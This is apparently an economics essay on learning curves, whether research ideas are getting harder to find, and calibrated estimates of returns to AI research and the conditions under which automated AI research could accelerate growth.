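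Lessons spread more easily in AI than in the older industries. A car plant has to pass a solution from one shift to the next, and IBM's engineers had to compare two factories in detail. An AI developer can put a lesson into the model's weights or its standing instructions, and every running copy then has it. If a thousand workshops had each done 100 jobs without sharing what they learned, pooling their experience would cut their costs by 89 per cent at a learning rate of 20 per cent.

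However, pooling does not by itself increase a large developer's advantage over a smaller one that also pools the experience of all its copies. If the larger developer has twice as many users, it has twice the experience and, at the same learning rate, makes 20 per cent fewer errors. The ratio would be the same for two aircraft makers if one had twice the other's experience. Easy copying helps a large developer mainly against rivals that cannot pool their experience, such as firms that rely on human specialists.

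To learn from usage, a developer also has to collect the records, separate useful corrections from mistaken ones and pay for more training. This is closer to the deliberate work in chip factories than to Arrow's idea of learning as a by-product of production. A contract that bars training on a customer's data removes much of the benefit, because usage counts as experience only if the developer can learn from it.

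The disagreement over memory chips is relevant to AI because models are replaced quickly. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models only months old, so experience that applied to only one model would soon lose its value. Records of what users want should stay useful longer, but records of an old model's mistakes are of little use if the new model no longer makes them.

Rivals can also learn from a developer's experience. If MiniMax extracted millions of exchanges from Claude, as Anthropic claims, it may have obtained some of the lessons in Claude's answers without Claude's users. No one has published a figure for AI comparable to Irwin and Klenow's one third. If the figure for AI were also one third, a 2-to-1 lead in users would give about half the advantage it would give under perfect secrecy.

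Falling AI prices are not evidence of learning from users. A task costs less with Opus 5.5 both because Anthropic cut the price and because the model is more efficient, and the efficiency may come from research that would have succeeded with far fewer users. If research alone halved the cost of a task every year while cumulative usage quadrupled, a chart of cost against cumulative usage would show a learning rate of 29 per cent.

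Comparisons between AI developers have the same problem. Developers with more users tend to have more revenue, and so more chips and researchers, all of which can improve a model. A better model also attracts more users. No study of AI developers yet seems to separate these effects as the wartime data did, so the claim that more users produce better models remains plausible, but the effect is unmeasured.

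A developer could test part of this directly by training two otherwise identical models, one on feedback from all its users and the other on feedback from a random half, and comparing their errors on new tasks. If the first model made 20 per cent fewer errors, a lead in users could sustain itself once the elasticity of usage with respect to errors exceeded about 3. If it made only 2 per cent fewer, the elasticity would have to exceed 34, which is hard to imagine. The test would not measure what engineers learn from reading about failures and from running the chips.

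## Historical series: are ideas getting harder to find?

Some industries have records of research spending going back fifty years or more, and economists have used them to estimate the difficulty exponent, β. This exponent determines how much a larger research budget is worth in the long run. The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which reports that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity has fallen similarly in nearly every other field the paper covers.

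### Dividing growth by researchers

A working paper from 2017 sets out the method. Bloom and colleagues divide the growth rate of ideas by the number of people looking for them:

research productivity = growth rate of A / effective number of researchers

Romer's growth equation implies that this ratio stays constant, while a positive β implies that it falls as ideas accumulate.

Nobody can count ideas directly, so the numerator is the growth of something that ideas improve, such as the number of transistors on a chip or corn yields. For the denominator, Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men. If those earnings are $100,000, a field that spends $10 billion counts as having 100,000 effective researchers, even if part of the money goes on equipment.

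Dividing spending by earnings avoids mistaking rising wages for falling research productivity. Suppose a field employs the same 1,000 researchers for decades and improves by 2 per cent a year throughout. If wages double in that time, so does the field's spending, and growth divided by spending halves, even though the same people are making the same progress. The method also allows for a shortage of talent, because less able researchers presumably earn less and so add less to the total.

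For the whole American economy, the measure of progress is growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more workers and machines don't account for. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold, while this growth rate fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 per cent a year. At that pace, research has to double every 13 years to keep the economy growing at the same rate.

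National figures are consistent with Young's explanation, in which research per product stays constant while the number of products grows, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual products and firms.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | up 23 times | down 41 times | about 3.1 |
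| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | up 18 times | down 18 times | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23 times | down 52 times | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 5 times | down 12 times | 4.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7 times | up 1.7 times | −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | up 9 times | down 5 times | – |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | up 16 times | down 23 times | – |
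| Sales of listed firms | 3 decades | up 3.8 times | down 9.2 times | 1.1 |

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. Growth has held steady at 35 per cent a year while the number of researchers has risen 18-fold, so research productivity, measured as growth per researcher, has fallen by a factor of 18. The size of the increase in researchers depends on which firms are included and how their spending is added up. Bloom and colleagues combined 30 chip makers with 11 makers of chip-making equipment, and their alternative methods of adding up spending give increases of 8-fold to 26-fold. Intel's spending rose 347-fold, but that mostly reflects how small Intel was in 1971, when it did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research.

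Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better seeds grew much faster than yields did. The increase in research is smaller if work on pesticides and herbicides is included, and by that broader measure research became more productive only for cotton.

In medicine, the number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year has shown little trend, while drug companies' research has grown ninefold. Bloom and colleagues also estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates from cancer and heart disease, using scientific publications and clinical trials to measure research effort. Each publication of a cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. The figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a field may get easier for a while before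 it gets harder.

The company data bear most directly on whether a larger enterprise grows faster. They cover listed American companies that report research spending, with growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker as a proxy for new ideas. Among 469 companies with data for three decades, research effort nearly quadrupled, while research productivity measured by sales fell ninefold and rose at only 12 per cent of companies. Companies that expanded their research generally did not grow proportionally faster.

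But company sales are a poor measure of ideas. A young company may grow quickly until it has filled its market and then slow down, however good its research is. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a company's sales shrank. When Bloom and colleagues included those companies and set their growth to 1 per cent a year, research productivity still fell nearly eightfold.

### What doubling everything would bring

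Bloom and colleagues calculate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which ideas accumulate. For chips, this is 7 per cent a year divided by 35 per cent, or 0.2. For the whole economy, it is about 5 per cent divided by 1.5 per cent. The 2017 working paper gives an exact figure of 3.4, and the published version gives about 3.1.

Each doubling of transistors per chip cuts research productivity by 13 per cent, whereas each doubling of the economy's stock of ideas would cut it by 88 per cent. Research productivity still falls faster over time for chips than for the economy, because transistor counts grow far faster than total factor productivity. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research on chips grew so quickly because chips are useful almost everywhere, which made it worth paying for ever less productive research.

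An enterprise that doubles all its inputs eventually multiplies its output by 2^(1 + r), as the growth models showed, where r is λ divided by β. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, so r is about 0.32 for the economy and 5 for chips:

- With the economy's β of 3.1, doubling everything multiplies output by about 2.5.
- With the β of 0.2 for chips, it multiplies output by 64.

For chips, doubling the number of factories doubles the number of chips made, while doubling research eventually increases the number of transistors on each chip 32-fold.

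These gains take decades to arrive. The table compares output with what it would have been without the doubling, assuming that ideas would have kept growing by 1.5 per cent a year in the economy and by 35 per cent a year in chips.

| Years after doubling all inputs | Output, β = 3.1 | Output, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 5 | 2.1 times | 7 times |
| 10 | 2.2 times | 15 times |
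| 20 | 2.3 times | 33 times |
| 40 | 2.4 times | 55 times |
| In the end | 2.5 times | 64 times |

An enterprise also has to keep its research at twice the original path for all that time. If its rivals catch up in spending after five years, it will have gained only a small part of the eventual advantage.

The value of λ hardly affects these results, because in the long run r is the growth rate of ideas divided by the growth rate of research. Assuming a lower λ also lowers the β estimated from the same records, so r stays about the same.

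The figure of 64 is much less reliable than the figure of 2.5, because a small error in β has a large effect on the result when β is close to zero. The 64 becomes 71 if β is not rounded to 0.2. It rises to more than 300 with the slowest-growing industry-wide count of chip research, and falls to about 49 with the fastest-growing.

It also assumes that a chip with 32 times the transistors is worth 32 times as much. Suppose each doubling of transistors makes a chip only 20 per cent more useful. Five doublings then make it 2.5 times as useful, and doubling everything multiplies the value of output by 5 instead of 64. Comparing β across fields can mislead for the same reason. The economy's β refers to doublings of productivity, which are rare, while the β for chips refers to doublings of transistor counts, which happen every two years.

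Above all, both results describe a whole industry or country, not a single company. If Intel had doubled its research in 1971, the industry's total would have risen by 0.4 per cent. With an r of 5, that would eventually have added about 2 per cent to the number of transistors per chip. Intel's rivals would have shared this gain if the new knowledge had spread across the industry. The large r for chips therefore doesn't imply that the largest chip maker should have moved far ahead of the others.

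### Percentages or transistors

Shortly after the working paper appeared, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) conceded in *Should-Read* that research has become less productive if the standard is a constant percentage improvement per researcher, but he asked why that should be the standard.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show that estimates of chip researchers' productivity depend heavily on how much each idea is assumed to add. The number of transistors that a year's progress adds to a chip was more than a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. Using the same records of transistors and researchers, each researcher became about 64,000 times more productive over the period if every idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but 18 times less productive if every idea adds a fixed percentage.

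Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is convenient, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title in some ways. They chose the definition to test growth models like Romer's, and the result for chips is clear as a test of those models.

The definition of an idea makes no difference to returns to scale, because r is calculated from how fast transistor counts and research effort have grown. With a β of 0.2, researchers add more transistors every year but a smaller percentage, so both of Guzey's descriptions are correct.

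Guzey and colleagues also object that the definition of the output of ideas changes between cases. Bloom and colleagues use percentage growth for chips and crops but years of life for medicine, because life expectancy in the United States has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950. Guzey and colleagues argue that if researchers choose the measure that has grown steadily, the output of ideas will look constant in every field, and research productivity will fall wherever the number of researchers has risen. They calculate that medical research would have become 1.2 times more productive between 1975 and 2006 if Bloom and colleagues had assumed that each extra year of life takes more ideas than the one before.

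The criticism is fair for medicine, and the paper gives no β for its medical cases because the value would depend on the units. The criticism is weaker for crops. Guzey and colleagues point out that yields have grown by a roughly constant number of bushels rather than a constant percentage. But yields only about doubled, so measuring growth in bushels would still show the productivity of corn-seed research falling by a factor of more than 20. The choice between absolute and percentage growth matters so much for chips because the number of transistors grew about a millionfold.

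Guzey and colleagues also object that studying existing fields misses the new ones that replace them. An economist writing a century or two ago would have had to study gears, relays or vacuum tubes, and would have missed the transistor. In an interview they quote, Bloom agreed that progress in any single area is bound to slow down, and said the question was whether enough new fields appear to make up for it. His paper's answer is that research productivity has also fallen for the economy as a whole, which includes every new field. Guzey and colleagues reject that answer because it relies on total factor productivity, which they consider a terrible measure of innovation.

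Factors other than research also affect total factor productivity. If they slowed growth, the estimate of the economy's β is too high and the figure of 2.5 is too low. But slower growth accounts for less than a factor of 2 in the 41-fold decline, and the increase in research accounts for the rest.

### Scarcer ideas or weaker markets

Growth may also have slowed because companies make less use of the ideas they find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, using patent records for all American firms over 45 years. They measured separately how many patents firms get from their research and how much firms grow after getting them, two steps that Bloom and colleagues had combined.

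Patents per unit of research have increased on average, and the percentage rise in patents from one per cent more research is flat or rising. Firms whose patents grow faster also have faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship has stayed fairly steady. But the growth that remains after allowing for patents has fallen. Fort and colleagues conclude that research contributes as much to growth as it did four decades ago, and that growth has weakened for other reasons.

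*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk magazine essay about the 2025 version of the study, reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50 per cent since 1977, though the data vary too much to rule out no change. Firms also produce three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The telephone and the typewriter are among the top scorers on this measure.

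An essay in Asterisk attributes the slowdown to markets no longer shifting customers towards the best firms. Suppose two firms share a market equally, and one produces 100 units per worker and the other 50. If both improve by 10 per cent, the average rises from 75 to 82.5. But if the better firm's share also drops to 40 per cent, the average reaches only 77. Each firm's research is equally successful in both cases, but the industry's productivity grows by less than 3 per cent instead of 10. The essay cites American census data in which less productive firms have gained market share, and a study by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates that attributes most of the problem to lagging firms failing to catch up with leaders.

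Patents are also an imperfect measure of new ideas. A company can split one invention into several patents or file them mainly to obstruct competitors, and a patent that influences many later patents hasn't necessarily raised anyone's output. The stock market's valuation of the average patent has fallen over time. Asterisk takes this as evidence that markets reward good technology less than before, but the valuation would also fall if the typical invention had become less useful.

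Weak markets also can't easily explain the result for chips. The number of transistors on a chip is a property of the product and doesn't depend on which company sells the most. That number kept doubling on schedule, but doing so took 18 times as many researchers. The explanation fits crops better, because farmers might not buy improved seeds, and it fits the national figures best.

If Fort and colleagues are right, the economy's β overstates how hard research has become, and an enterprise that uses its own discoveries has stronger increasing returns than the figure of 2.5 implies. The failure of lagging firms to catch up would also help a leading company keep its advantage, even if its returns to research were modest.

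### What manufacturers earn from research

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) argue in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that if research productivity at private firms were falling by 8 to 10 per cent a year, companies should be cutting their research, but they have been expanding it. Higher returns may explain why. Census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 suggest that a one per cent increase in research now raises a firm's output by a substantially larger percentage than it once did, and that the value of an additional dollar of accumulated research has about doubled since the 1970s.

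This is consistent with what Bloom and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose that doubling a company's research always raises its productivity by 7 per cent, and that the company doubles its research every ten years. Its productivity then grows by 7 per cent each decade, with twice as many researchers each time. Bloom and colleagues would find that research productivity halves every decade, while Ando and colleagues would find that the effect of one per cent more research hasn't changed. Ando and colleagues' measure is closer to r than to research productivity, and r determines returns to scale. A rise in their measure therefore supports the view that larger enterprises will have an advantage.

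Part of that advantage may come at the expense of rivals. Ando and colleagues measure output by revenue, which rises when a firm makes something more useful but also when it takes customers from a competitor. They infer that research now loses its value faster because rivals' research has become more effective too. For instance, the spreadsheet program VisiCalc, released in 1979, soon had more than 18 competitors, and a new product from Lotus replaced it as the market leader in 1983.

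Faster obsolescence limits how large a lead can become. If a company spends $100 million a year on research and its past research loses 10 per cent of its value annually, the value of its accumulated research levels off at $1 billion. If the loss is 30 per cent, it levels off at about $333 million. If the company stopped doing research, that value would halve in about six and a half years in the first case and in under two years in the second. Ando and colleagues use faster obsolescence to explain how research can pay better for the firm while adding less to productivity growth.

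They also found that research raises output more at market leaders and in industries that rely heavily on digital technology, and less at young and small firms. That fits the idea that size makes research more valuable, since a large firm can apply an improvement to more sales. But it could instead mean that firms with better research became leaders.

### The burden of knowledge

Research productivity can fall even if the best ideas aren't gone. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) proposed that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute anything new, which he called the burden of knowledge. As evidence, he documented that the age at which inventors receive their first patent had risen and that research teams had grown.

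Longer training alone has a fairly small effect. A researcher who retires at 65 and reaches the frontier at 30 instead of 25 has 35 productive years instead of 40, a loss of an eighth. Specialisation could have a larger effect. If people can master only a narrow part of their field, a problem that one person used to solve may need a team of four. Progress per researcher would then fall by three quarters, even if there were as many good ideas left as ever.

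Bloom and colleagues mention other possible causes. Established companies may be doing more research to defend their position than to improve their products, or a decline in publicly funded basic research may have left companies with less to build on. The historical series can't separate either of these causes from a shortage of ideas, because all three reduce growth per researcher.

The cause of the decline matters when AI systems do the research, because copies of a trained model don't each have to learn the field, and one model can know many specialities. If the burden of knowledge accounts for much of the historical decline, a β estimated from records of human research is too high for AI researchers. If the easy discoveries have simply been made, AI researchers will face the same shortage, and may reach it sooner because they would use up the remaining ideas faster.

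### How much of the advantage survives

Falling research productivity makes it harder to get far ahead. To end up with twice its rival's stock of ideas, an enterprise needs 8.6 times as much research as its rival if β is 3.1, but only 15 per cent more if β is 0.2.

Increasing returns remain even when ideas get harder to find. With the economy's β, doubling all inputs eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 25 per cent, and the new half of the enterprise would have to be less than 60 per cent as productive as the original half to cancel that gain. For corn seeds, where β is 7.2, the stock of ideas rises by only 10 per cent, so a second factory that is 80 per cent as productive as the first, like the weaker one in the disk-drive example, is enough to cancel the gain.

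## Calibrated estimates: returns to AI research

AI developers have no fifty-year record of research spending like those for chips and corn, so economists have estimated r, the return to research, by combining estimates from other kinds of software with a few years of figures on language models. Most of the results lie between about 0.5 and 4. By the formula from the growth models, an enterprise that doubles all its inputs eventually gets 2.8 times the output if r is 0.5, four times if it is 1, and 32 times if it is 4. If r is above 1, fully automated research on a fixed number of chips would keep speeding up.

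### Dividing one growth rate by another

For AI, the stock of ideas usually means algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If developers need only a third of last year's computing to match last year's model, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The simplest estimate of r is then:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

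Both growth rates have to be logarithmic. If efficiency triples in a year while research effort doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or 1.58. If both triple, r is 1.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method. It is exact if ideas and research effort have both settled into constant growth rates. The table shows what can happen otherwise. In its example, the true r is 1 (λ and β both equal 1), and ideas and effort each grew by 10 per cent a year until effort suddenly began to double every year.

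| Years after the change | Research effort | Stock of ideas | r from dividing the growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1.14 times | 0.19 |
| 5 | 32 times | 5.3 times | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 142 times | 0.71 |

Extra research takes years to show its full effect on the stock of ideas, so the naive method underestimates r after a sudden expansion and overestimates it after a slowdown. If research effort stopped growing, ideas would still accumulate for a while, and the method would give an infinite r.

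Erdil and colleagues also fitted statistical models that don't require perfectly steady growth. For the American economy, using the same data as Bloom and colleagues, they got an r of about 0.25 instead of 0.32. But productivity and the number of researchers rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data are worth only about three years for telling λ and β apart. The data can't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research has no effect on productivity. An estimate of r therefore depends on having reasons beyond these data to believe that research caused the progress.

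### Chess engines and other software

The best data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each new version improves its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into savings in computing. They counted a gain of about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency, because running the program with twice the computing raises its rating by roughly that much. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

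*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI's summary of the study, reports an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is slightly below 1, but the data are also compatible with a value slightly above 1.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement, so each estimate is based on a single data point. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing in the field. The last column shows the result of applying the growth-model formula to each r.

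| Field | What became more efficient | r | Output from doubling everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Computing needed for a given playing strength | 0.8 | 3.5 times |
| Linear programming | Solving optimisation problems | 1.1 | 4.3 times |
| Computer vision | Computing needed to train a model | 1.4 | 5.3 times |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of practice a program needs | 1.6 | 6.1 times |
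| Boolean satisfiability | Solving logic puzzles | 3.5 | 23 times |

All five figures are well above the 2.5 times implied by the records for the whole economy, but none differs from 1 by a statistically significant margin. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess, where the data are best, and treats the result as weak evidence against self-sustaining acceleration.

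The choice of whom to count as a researcher can by itself move r across the threshold. Epoch AI has estimated that efficiency in image recognition doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If the number of researchers in the whole field had doubled every year, r would be 1.3. If we counted only researchers at the leading laboratories, and their number had tripled every year, r would be 0.8. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow measures, such as a count of researchers at leading laboratories, often grow much faster in a young field because they start from a small base.

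Later models take different values of r from this evidence. *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation affects the economy, summarises the software estimates as an r of 1.25, while Davidson, Halperin and colleagues take about 1 from the same study. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) found that the available estimates lie on both sides of 1 and that the data behind them are poor.

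### How fast language models have improved

Language models are closer to what AI developers sell, but estimates of their progress vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several. Some cover only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and others include everything a developer does to improve a model.

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that pretraining efficiency triples every year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that it grows by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. For all methods together, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated a factor of 3.5 a year, and Anson Ho (2026) estimated 10.

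To calculate r from these rates, we also need the growth rate of research effort. Staff numbers at leading developers have grown two- to threefold a year, so the table gives r for both ends of that range.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5 times | 1.3 | 0.8 |
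| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, all methods | 3.5 times | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Ho, all methods | 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Each rate is uncertain too. For pretraining, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a doubling every 5 months (5.3 times a year) to one every 14 months (1.8 times a year). Most of the evidence also concerns older models, because outsiders know little about how much computing power developers have used since 2024.

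Staff numbers leave out the chips that developers use for experiments. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If a developer spends its research budget efficiently, research effort grows at the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated that about a third of the cost of training a model goes on researchers' pay. Suppose the other two thirds pay for computing, staff numbers double every year and the developer's chips grow as fast as the world's. Research effort then grows 2.8-fold a year. If efficiency triples every year, r is 1.07, compared with 1.58 when only staff are counted.

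### Holding the chips fixed

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies these estimates to a scenario in which AI systems take over all software research while the number of chips stays the same. It starts from 1.4 for computer vision and the estimates for other software, then raises them for two reasons. Fine-tuning, better prompts and faster ways of running a model multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of 2. New capabilities, such as ChatGPT's ability to hold a conversation, don't appear in efficiency measures and might add another factor of 2. Forethought's best guess for r is therefore 1 to 4.

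Nobody has measured either adjustment, and a factor of 2 would raise the chess estimate from 0.83 to 1.7. But ignoring these gains would also be a mistake, because a developer that makes its models more useful has improved its ideas even if the models are no cheaper to train.

Forethought then lowers its estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because past progress happened while computing was growing quickly. Some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from running more and larger experiments. Researchers may also have made the easiest discoveries at each new scale of computing, and with a fixed number of chips there would be no new scales to explore.

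The size of this correction depends on whether better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs. In the example above, a third of research effort came from people and two thirds from computing. Suppose AI systems replace the people. If better algorithms increase only AI labour, each one per cent rise in efficiency raises research effort by a third of a per cent. This reduces the strength of the feedback from 1.07 to 0.36, and progress slows. If better algorithms also let the same chips run proportionally more experiments, the strength stays at 1.07, just above the threshold.

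Forethought gives several reasons why experiments might come to need less computing. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing, so small tests can sometimes replace large ones. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully and stop them once the result is clear. Epoch AI is more cautious, noting that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, which suggests that software progress may depend on better hardware.

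Even an r below 1 could bring a period of fast progress. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and AI software takes a month to double in efficiency when automation begins. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but AI software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year.

Long training runs might also slow progress, since a new model can take months to train. Forethought expects this to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it, because developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut its training time to a third and still use ten times as much effective compute.

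### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

To estimate algorithmic efficiency, researchers work out how much capability should have risen because of extra computing, then credit algorithms with the rest. Most estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing for models of every size. Gundlach and colleagues found much faster progress at large scales than at small ones, which contradicts this assumption. Over seven years, a rate of 2.5 times a year compounds to a 610-fold gain, and 1.5 times a year to only 17-fold.

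*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where T is the computing used for training and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms then help only if the developer has enough computing to use them.

| | Algorithms (A) | Training computing (T) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
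| At the start | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Both increase tenfold | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Only algorithms improve | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

When computing and algorithms both improve, capability rises a hundredfold. A researcher who expected the extra computing to raise capability tenfold would credit algorithms with the other factor of ten. But when algorithms improve alone, capability doesn't change, so an r estimated while computing was growing could be far too high for a developer with a fixed number of chips.

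In the same case, suppose two competing developers both use algorithms of quality 100, perhaps because someone has published them, and one has 100 units of training computing while the other has 10. The larger reaches a capability of 10,000 and the smaller only 100. A tenfold advantage in computing becomes a hundredfold advantage in capability, even though neither has secret algorithms. In the disk-drive example, sharing the better design removed the larger firm's disproportionate advantage. Sharing algorithms may not remove such an advantage if the algorithms depend on scale.

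The real effect is certainly weaker than in this extreme case, since Gundlach and colleagues found that small models improved too. Developers may also have found algorithms that work well at large scales because they expected to have more computing power every year. A developer with a fixed number of chips would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at small scales, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

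### Automating several kinds of research

Better chips, like better software, make it possible to run more AI researchers, and AI can help to design those chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) calculate how much research AI would have to automate, and in which fields, for growth to become explosive.

Their model uses a matrix of how strongly progress in each field speeds up every other field. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1. For two fields, a simplified version needs only addition.

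Suppose the amount of AI labour is proportional to the efficiency of software multiplied by the efficiency of chips. If this product rises by 1 per cent, AI labour also rises by 1 per cent. If AI accounts for a share f of research effort in some field, effort there rises by f per cent, and the field's technology eventually improves by f × r per cent. The feedback sustains itself if the improvements in software and chips add up to more than the original 1 per cent:

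(f × r for software) + (f × r for chips) > 1

This formula reproduces three of the four thresholds in Davidson and colleagues' paper when r is 1 for software and 5 for chips. The value for chips is the one derived from the records of Moore's law.

| Where AI does part of the work | Strength of feedback | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Research on hardware | 5f | 20% |
| Research on software and hardware | 6f | 17% |
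| Research on software | f | 100%, which is only just enough |
| Everywhere | More than 6f | 13% |

The threshold is lowest when AI works everywhere because automation then also raises ordinary output, which pays for more chips and research.

Hardware matters more than software here only because its r is so much higher, and both values are uncertain. Automating 80 per cent of software research would be enough if r for software were 1.25, as *GATE* assumes, but even full automation would not be enough if r were 0.83, as it is for chess. Tom Davidson earlier estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for the kind of chip AI developers use, though Forethought notes that both figures may be too high.

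The threshold of 13 or 20 per cent comes from a simplified formula, which assumes that additional AI labour remains equally useful however much of it there is. If some tasks still need people, those tasks eventually slow the rest, and the feedback weakens. Growth could then speed up for a while and slow down again. The formula also leaves out timing. A developer can install new software on its existing chips straight away, but it has to wait for a factory to make chips with a better design.

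The strongest feedback in this model comes from better chips, but it is also the hardest for a single developer to keep to itself. Most developers buy chips that their rivals can buy too, so a better chip would speed up the whole industry. Software discoveries are easier to keep secret, but software research alone is only just at the threshold. The industry could therefore grow rapidly without its largest company pulling ahead.

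### How much each new model would have to help

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, takes another approach. Instead of assuming that AI has automated some share of research, it asks how much more research each improvement in AI makes possible. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Acceleration sustains itself if:

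r × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

For r, the paper assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. The third factor is 6.5 in logarithmic units, so doubling training compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. The paper assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The middle factor then has to be at least 1/6.5, which means each index point has to raise research effort by at least about 15 per cent.

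Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if its research became at least 15 per cent more productive when it switched to the newer model.

The paper roughly estimates the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, a gain of about 9 per cent per point (ln 4 / 16). Meeting the condition would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

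On these figures, the feedback has a strength of about 0.56 (0.087 × 6.5), which is too weak to sustain acceleration. If the strength stayed at 0.56, growth in human researchers and chips would still eventually produce 2.3 times as much growth in algorithmic efficiency as without the feedback.

The paper calls the calculation very rough, and it has almost no direct evidence for the middle factor. The figure of 9 per cent could be wrong in either direction:

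- The fourfold gain is what engineers themselves reported, and the paper considers it very likely too high.
- It applies to people's work and not to the computing used in experiments. If people account for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total effort by only 59 per cent, or about 3 per cent per index point.
- The reports come from users of Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the difference between two other models.
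- An average over 16 points may hide a recent increase. If the first eight points made research 1.4 times as productive and the last eight made it another 2.9 times as productive, the recent gain would be about 13 per cent per point.

The authors expect the gain per point to keep rising. They point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, both of which were almost useless for research. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun but could begin soon.

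The 15 per cent threshold is no more certain than the 9 per cent figure. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, and research effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so the observed 9 per cent would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation leaves this out because nobody outside the company knows the starting share. Such a sudden change also violates the assumption of steady growth, so dividing the two growth rates may no longer give the right r.

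The factor of 6.5 is the best measured of the three, but it relies on algorithms and computing being interchangeable. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that new algorithms work best at large scales, better algorithms on a fixed number of chips might raise the index by less than extra computing would.

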